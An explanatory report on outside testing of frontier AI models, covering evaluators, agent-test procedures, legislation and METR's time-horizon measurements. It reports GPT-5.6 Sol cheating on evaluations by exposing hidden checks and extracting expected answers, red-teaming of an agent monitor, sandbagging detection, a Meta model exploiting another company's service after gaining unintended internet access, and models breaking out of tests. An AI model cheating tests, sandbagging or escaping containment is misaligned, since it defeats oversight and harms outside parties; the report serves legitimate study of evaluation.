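# Third-party evaluation of frontier AI models for autonomy and cyber capabilities

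## What third-party evaluation is and who carries it out

Third-party evaluation of frontier AI models is the testing of the most capable general AI models by organisations outside the companies that train them. These companies, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The outside testers look for abilities that could do serious harm. They give much of their attention to autonomy, which is the ability to work for long stretches without human help, and to the ability to attack computer systems. Testing before a model's public release is called pre-deployment evaluation. Some evaluators now argue that testing should start earlier, while the developer is still training the model.

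Frontier developers also test their own models. They publish the results in a system card, a document released with a new model that reports its tests and safeguards. Readers can do little to check these results. Nobody outside the developer has the model before release, and the public version has refusals and filters that interfere with attempts to repeat the tests of dangerous abilities. Much of the evidence also stays confidential. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Readers therefore have to take the developer's word for which tests it ran, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities and whether it left out anything unflattering.

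The developer also wants to sell the model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched an institute in January 2026 to press for external audits. Its founding idea, as Fortune (2026) summed it up, is that AI companies should not "grade their own homework". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives a milder reason for inviting outsiders in, describing them as a protection against self-confirmation. Even an honest team can easily miss a flaw in a test it designed.

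### Evaluation, red-teaming, review and audit

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims, and draws its own conclusions. OpenAI counts three kinds of work as third-party evaluation: evaluations that outside teams run with their own methods, reviews of the developer's methods, and sessions in which subject experts try out a model and score its usefulness. It chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to critique it instead, and changed the retraining process in response.

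The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, classifies the same work by purpose. Outsiders may confirm what the developer did, test its claims by different methods, or provide additional expertise and labor. The last purpose does not fit the definition well (see the first hard case below).

In-house testing may use the same tasks and even the same software as an outside evaluation, but it differs in who runs the test and who judges the result.

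Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points. OpenAI uses the term only for stress tests of particular safeguards, while the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* uses it for experts' probing of both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. The target can also be something other than a model. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A list of vulnerabilities helps developers fix them, but it does not measure a model's capabilities.

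In a review of a risk report, an outsider examines a developer's written argument about how much danger its models pose, and may never use the models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. METR had much more evidence for its review of another section of the same report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both reviews count as third-party evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing documents alone has a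 weakness, because documents describe the safeguards a developer intended, which may differ from the ones it is running.

An audit checks a company's conduct or product against a written standard and reports whether it complies. For frontier models, such standards are mostly missing. METR says it has contributed to two standards for evaluation methodology, STREAM and AEF-1, but standards for how to evaluate a model do not set how safe it must be. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when the risk is loss of human control over AI. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. The AI Security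 Institute similarly judged in 2024 that the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. The problem is probably smaller for hacking, because it is usually clear whether a break-in worked, but somebody would still have to decide how much hacking ability is too much.

### From ARC Evals to METR

People have confused evaluation with auditing since the field's first well-known case. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team was called ARC Evals. The team tested several versions of the model for abilities relevant to power-seeking. It could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks being tested). It also never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer inputs and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card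 that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and the final version. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and it renamed itself METR in December.

Some observers thought this work and a similar exercise with Anthropic's Claude were audits. METR later said publicly that it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything" and described the two exercises as informal pilots or research collaborations. A confidentiality agreement covered the work, so METR was neither allowed nor required to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to release. METR also said that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

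METR has continued to caution against reading too much into its evaluations. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) warned the public not to rely on this work as formal oversight. In September, METR (2026) said its work on Claude Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### One agent test, step by step

Autonomy and hacking are hard to judge from a model's answers to questions, so evaluators test the model as an agent by giving it tools, such as a command line, and letting it pursue a goal over many steps. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this works and how many decisions go into a single number.

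The evaluator first needs the right version of the model. METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual refusals and filters. If a model refuses a hacking task, the evaluator can't tell whether the model could have done it. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers.

A language model by itself only produces text, and software called a scaffold turns that text into actions. METR used a ReAct ("reason" and "act") scaffold, in which the model writes some reasoning and a command, the scaffold executes the command and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. A poorly designed scaffold can make a strong model look weak, so evaluators put much of their effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability.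 The AI Security Institute's methods include prompt design, further training, extra tools and attempts to get around safeguards. The institute tunes these on one set of tasks and tests on another, since tuning on the test tasks would inflate the score.

An evaluation also has a task and an environment, which is the computer system the agent works in. METR's tasks came from its Time Horizon 1.1 suite of software problems. For cyber tests, the AI Security Institute makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system and the agent has to break in and find it.

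A scorer then decides whether the attempt succeeded. If the answer is a flag, a program can compare the submitted text with the correct text. Other tasks need hidden checks, a human expert, or a second model working from a marking guide written by experts. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's intermediate submissions in one task included code that revealed information about the hidden checks. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calls this cheating, by which it means raising a score by exploiting flaws in the test or breaking its rules. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold.

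A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat runs and report a range along with the best estimate. METR expresses its result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that the model completes with a given probability, here 50%. For the same set of runs, the estimate depended on how METR treated those in which it detected cheating. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its own tasks.

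The last step is the report, where the evaluator decides what the numbers support. METR published all three numbers and called none of them robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so the conclusion depended in part on trusting the developer.

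The cheating also shows why evaluators separate capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. METR was trying to measure capability when it found a propensity to cheat. A capability test needs the model's best effort under favourable conditions, and even one clean success is some evidence. A propensity test measures how often a model behaves a certain way under conditions close to ordinary use, and small changes can affect the result. METR believes that the wording of its instructions affected how often it saw cheating. Rare behaviour is especially hard to detect. The research group Transluce describes one approach in a project description on 3Blue1Brown's recruiting page, *3b1b Talent*. It trains a second model to write realistic prompts that draw out a given behaviour, then uses the results to set a lower bound on how often and how strongly the behaviour appears,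 which can show that a problem exists but cannot rule one out.

### The main evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It long focused on what agents can do, and has more recently begun to study whether they might act against human intentions and whether anyone would notice. Of the 15 model evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 came from partnerships with developers. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without their developers' involvement.

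Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security company. It runs controlled simulations to find out how people could misuse models in cyber operations, according to its *Introducing Frontier AI Security*. Irregular says its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and government agencies in Europe and the United States.

Apollo Research is best known for its work on scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. It tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's release in 2024. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026), a company with a social mission written into its legal form, and set up a separate team to build products for monitoring agents.

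Transluce is a nonprofit that mostly builds tools for other people's evaluations. Its software monitors agents, tests their behaviour and helps researchers interpret what goes on inside a model. Both developers and governments have used it.

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that began building its testing team in November 2023. It tests models for misuse, autonomy and the strength of their safeguards. It also publishes Inspect, a free software framework that other evaluators can use to write and run tests. The institute studies testing methods too, and in December 2025 it compared ten ways to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

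Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Associated Press later reported, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (carried by ABC News, 2026), that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

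### Two hard cases

Some developers buy test suites from outside firms and run them on their own models. Irregular said in 2025 that several leading developers were already using its evaluation platform, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic used Irregular's SOLVE scoring framework to vet the cyber risks of Claude 4. The outside firm may well write better tasks than the developer would, and the developer cannot quietly design them to suit its model. But the firm supplies only the tasks, the environment and perhaps the scorer. The developer still chooses the model version, builds the scaffold, decides how many runs to make and how to treat suspicious ones, and writes the report. One of those decisions changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to more than 270.

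This is in-house testing with outside equipment, so a system card that names the supplier should not count as reporting an independent result. The Frontier Model Forum would probably classify such an arrangement as supplementation, which it describes as more about adding expertise or capacity than evaluating safety claims. The classification changes if the supplier's staff run the suite and state their conclusions. Irregular also took part directly in the security evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which comes closer to third-party evaluation, depending on who had the final say over the findings.

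The second case is a government institute that tests a model under a voluntary agreement. NIST announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers often give the institutes models with safeguards reduced or removed. Sources differ on whether to call this third-party evaluation. The AI Security Institute refers to evaluations by "governments or other third parties", while OpenAI lists its work with the British and American institutes separately from its third-party assessments. Under the definition used here, a government institute qualifies if it is outside the developer and reaches its own conclusions.

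The voluntary basis does not change that, although it gives the developer leverage. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that evaluators who depend on developers for voluntary access "have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Private evaluators also depend on voluntary access, so a rule that excluded voluntary testing would exclude most of the field.

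The American center's silence is a bigger problem. An institute can test a model thoroughly and tell its government everything it found, which may be what national security requires. But if it publishes nothing, everyone else has only the developer's account of the model.

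## How developers and governments engage evaluators

Most outside tests of frontier models begin with an invitation from the developer. METR could test the DeepSeek and Qwen models without an invitation because anyone can download them, but nobody can test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic without the company's help. The evaluator and developer therefore have to agree on what the evaluator will examine, when, with which version of the model and under what conditions. METR's staff worked with OpenAI on GPT-4 in 2023 and on GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 under quite different terms.

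### From proposal to system card

The first step is to set the evaluation's scope. Members of the Frontier Model Forum base it partly on how close the model is to a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's own safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. For a model well below every threshold, the Forum thinks it may be enough for an outsider to confirm the developer's work. A model near a threshold may also need tests that the outsider designs. The developer therefore judges how close the model is to a threshold before anyone else has examined it.

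Evaluators can check a developer's work by rerunning its tests, usually those with surprising results or with scores just under a threshold. Reruns catch programming mistakes, biased scoring and results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt. Evaluators can also review the methodology to see whether a test measures the right thing, for example whether capture-the-flag exercises require real hacking skill or only skill at puzzles. A methodology review will not catch a mistake in the code that runs the test. Evaluators can also check the developer's whole argument for releasing a model for faults, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. These checks stay mostly within the developer's own framework, so they can miss an ability that nobody at the developer thought to look for.

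The evaluator usually signs a confidentiality agreement, because it will see an unreleased product and may learn enough about the safeguards to defeat them. The agreement for GPT-4 kept METR staff's findings private.

The time between receiving a model and its release limits what an evaluator can test. In its early plans, the AI Security Institute described three levels of testing. Automated tests run in a few days, but checking the results and writing a report brings the total to one to two weeks. If these tests show a worrying jump in ability, the institute wants another one to two weeks for manual work, such as tailoring prompts to the model and devising new attacks on its safeguards. The deepest level takes several weeks and adds full red-teaming by experts and sometimes an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. An evaluator who receives a model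 two weeks before release can finish the automated tests but has no time to follow up a bad result.

The developer also decides which version of the model to supply. METR's staff received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of GPT-4. An evaluator who wants to repeat the developer's tests also needs the original prompts, settings and scoring rules, and the Forum concedes that this is often difficult to arrange.

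Developers commonly see a draft before publication. For reviews of a safety argument, the Forum recommends several rounds of feedback, which help clear up misunderstandings. These rounds also let the developer ask for changes, and the evaluator's freedom to refuse depends on the publishing terms. Finally, the developer describes the work in its system card. Readers had few other sources on the GPT-4 tests, but METR also published its own report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

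### Four kinds of arrangement

Developers hire Irregular under commercial contracts for specialist skills or for extra staff in the busy weeks before a release, help the Forum calls supplementation. The client decides what to buy, and the supplier's wish for repeat business may influence what it reports. The supplier may also run the test environment, in which case its mistakes can cause problems for the developer. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) relayed a report that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 unintended internet access during a cybersecurity test. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service.

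METR accepts no money from AI companies. Donations cover most of its costs, and it turns down any that come from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models. METR calls the amount "significant" and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It says that independent funding has been crucial to its freedom to choose research directions. An evaluator that doesn't need a developer's fee can also refuse bad terms, although the developer can still choose not to invite METR to test its next model.

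Government institutes also work through voluntary agreements. When they design tests, they can use sensitive information about national security threats that a private evaluator would struggle to get. The American institute made its first such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to a news report reposted on longform.social. It planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The Trump administration added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios called this a sharp change in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), because the administration had at first put rapid innovation ahead of safety rules. The institutes work partly for their own governments, which want to know what AI developments to expect.

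In the fourth arrangement, a government hires the evaluator. The European AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, has a technical assistance contract with METR for advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The contract provides a small part of METR's income. A developer has no say in whom the regulator hires. However, the contract as METR describes it is about methods, and does not by itself give METR permission to test a particular model. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so a regulator could in principle use an evaluator the developer had not chosen.

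METR takes part in three of these arrangements. It tests models for developers without charging a fee, partners with the UK's AI Security Institute, which also funds it, and advises the European regulator. This overlap is probably hard to avoid in such a small field, but it means that an organisation advising the regulator also depends on the goodwill of the regulated companies.

### What the law requires

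The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but does not require them to use outside evaluators. Companies can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to doing their own testing. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models and adequate information security.

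The Code exempts developers from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that already counts as safe. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could apply often. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models, so the Commission's reading of these exceptions could now affect whether a developer is fined.

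California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires independent third-party audits. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies this requirement as the main difference between the bill and the laws in California and New York. A proposal before the Massachusetts senate would require developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

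The federal government has so far kept to a voluntary scheme. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and for a government review before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, advises developers to allow for a review period of up to 30 days. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, from the law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval for models.

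The testing framework was due on 1 August. On 4 August the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Only a select group of companies would know the details, and Nolan found that smaller developers were unhappy about this. The test questions should be secret because a developer could otherwise train its model on them. There seems to be less reason to keep the procedure secret, and doing so prevents companies outside the group from preparing for the tests and independent researchers from judging whether the procedure is any good.

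### The promises of autumn 2026

After several models broke out of their tests over the summer, governments and companies made a series of promises about outside evaluation. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and for qualified external experts to assess models with enough access to judge the risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

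A week later, six American companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three layers.

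Under the accord, an outside party examines the company's controls. This is useful because controls that exist only on paper provide no protection, but it is narrower than an independent test of what the model can do. The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. At least one signatory, Anthropic, is going well beyond periodic checks by giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

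Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed the Paris Call on 9 November, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories commit to rigorous safety standards with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The commitment on what developers themselves will do is much weaker. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a manner "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could comply without changing what it already does.

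Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands joined the September call for mandatory testing, then signed the Paris Call seven weeks later. The Paris Call is softer, but it brought in the companies themselves, along with France, Japan and the United Kingdom. It also includes a promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format, which could make results easier to compare if the signatories keep it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complained the agreement was too weak.

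### Should evaluators need a licence?

The main bill before the US Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would turn some of these promises into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in committee. One of its two outside checks would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor would need proven competence but not a licence.

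Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework itself is good enough. These verifiers would need a licence from the Commerce Department. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their proposed methods and their staff's qualifications. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

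A verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not keep a bad report to itself. The verifier would have a right to unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and its report would have to describe any material limits on that access. These terms are much stronger than those evaluators get by invitation. But neither the audit nor the verifier's report has to come before a model's release, so a developer could still release a model that no outsider had tested.

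The bill's definition of a frontier model also has a gap. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the department could raise this threshold by regulation but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that they would need no licence and could certify themselves. The two proposals otherwise have a fair amount in common and define a catastrophe in almost the same way, as more than 50 people dead or seriously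 injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers; competent auditors without a licence for yearly audits | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | Commerce sets them | Commerce has no power to set them |
| Payment | Developers may pay auditors, but not according to the result | Developers may pay evaluators, but not according to the result |
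| Imminent catastrophic risk | Verifier reports it within 72 hours | Evaluator reports it within 72 hours |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |

Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Licensing under the FRONTIER Act would not remove that incentive, because developers would still pick their verifiers, but it would let the government remove verifiers that are too lenient. Supporters of the bill also want competition. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy group Fathom, called for a market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Yet the bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless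 wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Their accountability would therefore depend mostly on the threat of losing their licence.

Licensing carries a political risk, because an administration could favour friendly verifiers or shut out critical ones. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. Hashim, though very critical of the draft, sees it as the work of a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch". Self-certification is still a poor remedy, because it removes the check on evaluators along with the danger of abuse. Published criteria for licences, with a right to challenge a refusal in court, would address that danger more directly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, yet the draft gives Commerce no power to do so. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on state laws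 and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

### The case for mandatory testing and the case against

The argument for requiring outside testing by law starts with competition between developers. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it warned that without the bill, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their own safety efforts. The same reasoning applies to outside testing, which takes time and may produce bad news just before a launch. A law would put every large developer under the same obligation, including those that have shown little interest in inviting evaluators. Evaluators with a legal right of access would also not have to worry about being invited back. Anthropic accepted much of this argument in June 2026, when it asked Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block dangerous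 models, as Quartz (2026) reported.

The most practical objection to requiring third-party evaluation is that there are too few evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that their results are difficult to compare without technical standards. The Forum represents developers, who have an interest in keeping control of the process, but the Code of Practice also suggests a shortage by making an exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one. If a legal duty took effect suddenly, inexperienced firms could fill the gap. The FRONTIER Act takes this into account by delaying the largest developers' obligation until a year after Commerce has licensed a verifier with the capacity to take a client. Verifiers could also delegate parts of the work to specialists while remaining responsible for all of it. The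 shortage is a good reason to phase the duty in, but it does little to justify having no duty, because few organisations will train evaluators for work that developers can cancel at will.

Cost is a weaker objection, because the heaviest duties would fall only on developers that had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Repeating a full set of tests does take considerable staff time and computing power, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the bill. The spending thresholds matter because the same duties could cripple a small company.

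Evaluators with full access would learn how a developer protects its models and where the protections are weak, so each additional evaluator increases the risk that this knowledge will leak. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could require the yearly auditors to work on company premises and could restrict what they copy or write down. Such rules reduce the risk but slow the work, and a developer could use them to make an unwelcome audit harder.

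Another objection to the FRONTIER Act is that it would require verifiers to judge whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which no existing test can determine. A verifier might measure hacking ability quite well and still have to guess how likely a disaster is and how much economic benefit would justify that risk. The AI Security Institute's early view that the science could not support certification applies fairly strongly to this requirement. For now, a law that requires developers to give qualified evaluators access and to publish the evaluators' findings is easier to justify than one that requires evaluators to declare a model acceptable.

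## Testing how far models can work on their own

Evaluators test autonomy mainly to get early warning of two dangers. The first is that a model could operate without human help or permission. In the worst case, known as rogue replication, it would copy itself onto computers that its developer does not control and keep running there. The second is that models could take over the research that produces better models. A developer whose AI did most of its research might produce new models faster than anyone could test them or build safeguards for them.

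Both dangers can arise inside a company before the public sees the model, as METR pointed out in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A test shortly before release may therefore come too late. METR responded by extrapolating the trend in capabilities, and used the report mainly to set an upper limit on the risk from models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months. Extrapolating a trend requires measuring old and new models on the same scale. METR's scale is the time horizon, which it introduced in March 2025.

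### Timing people on the tasks

METR begins with a collection of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, when it released Time Horizon 1.1. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical examples.

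METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and generally work with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.

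For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get a valid time this way, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. METR's Ajeya Cotra acknowledges in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that long tasks have estimated times more often than short ones. The estimates are therefore concentrated in the range that the newest models have reached.

The measured times are uncertain too. The average leaves out failed attempts, even though someone giving up after ten hours suggests that the task is long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. The people METR hired might also be consistently faster or slower than typical experts. If they differed from typical experts by as much as one person usually differs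 from another, every horizon would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a model measured at 12 hours could really be at 5 or 28.

The estimated growth rate changed much less. The time in which horizons double shifted by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected, since an error that stretches all the human times by the same factor also stretches all the horizons by the same factor. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR's chart shows.

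METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires start without the background knowledge of someone who does similar work every day. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Human times that are too long inflate the horizons, while leaving out failed attempts lowers them, and nobody has established which effect is larger.

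### Running the agents

METR first tries the model on a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set.

After the runs, METR looks for cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff look for more by hand. Several people review the flagged runs before METR finalizes the scores. The team also checks whether the agent had enough tokens to finish.

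The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because the software that runs them breaks down and some tasks need repair.

### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time and a set of successes and failures for each task. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. If *p* is the agent's probability of success and *t* is the time people need, the equation is:

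ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β · log₂(*t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α reflects the model's general ability. The slope, β, is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Because the equation uses the logarithm of time, lengthening a task from one hour to two lowers the agent's odds by the same factor as lengthening it from eight hours to sixteen. METR estimates α and β separately for each model. It gives less weight to tasks from large groups of similar tasks so that one type of problem does not dominate the result.

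The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which success and failure are equally likely. The log-odds are zero there, which gives *h* = 2^(α/β). The equation can then be rewritten in terms of the horizon:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(β · log₂(*t*/*h*)))

Suppose that a model has a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Since e^1.2 is about 3.32, the probability of success is 1 / 4.32, or about 23%. The same curve gives these values for other lengths:

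| Time people need | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

METR also reports the 80% horizon, where the odds of success are four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, and dividing it by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.3. The 80% horizon is therefore 2.3 doublings shorter than two hours, or about 24 minutes. A steeper curve would bring the two horizons closer together.

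Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the equation fits METR's data. They found that the time a task takes humans is generally a good guide to how hard it is for AI, which supports METR's basic idea. But between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

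This mostly affects the earlier part of the trend, because the 50% horizons of recent models are far above 30 minutes. It may still matter for 80% horizons, which are shorter. Nguyen and Fithian also found that using one slope for all models predicted results more accurately than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The calculation does not use release dates, so the method alone cannot have produced that pattern.

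### Too few long tasks

The estimate for a strong model depends heavily on the tasks it fails. If it completes nearly everything in the collection, the curve reaches 50% beyond the longest tasks, where METR has no data. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to only 31.

That was soon too few tasks for precise estimates. In early 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

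When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

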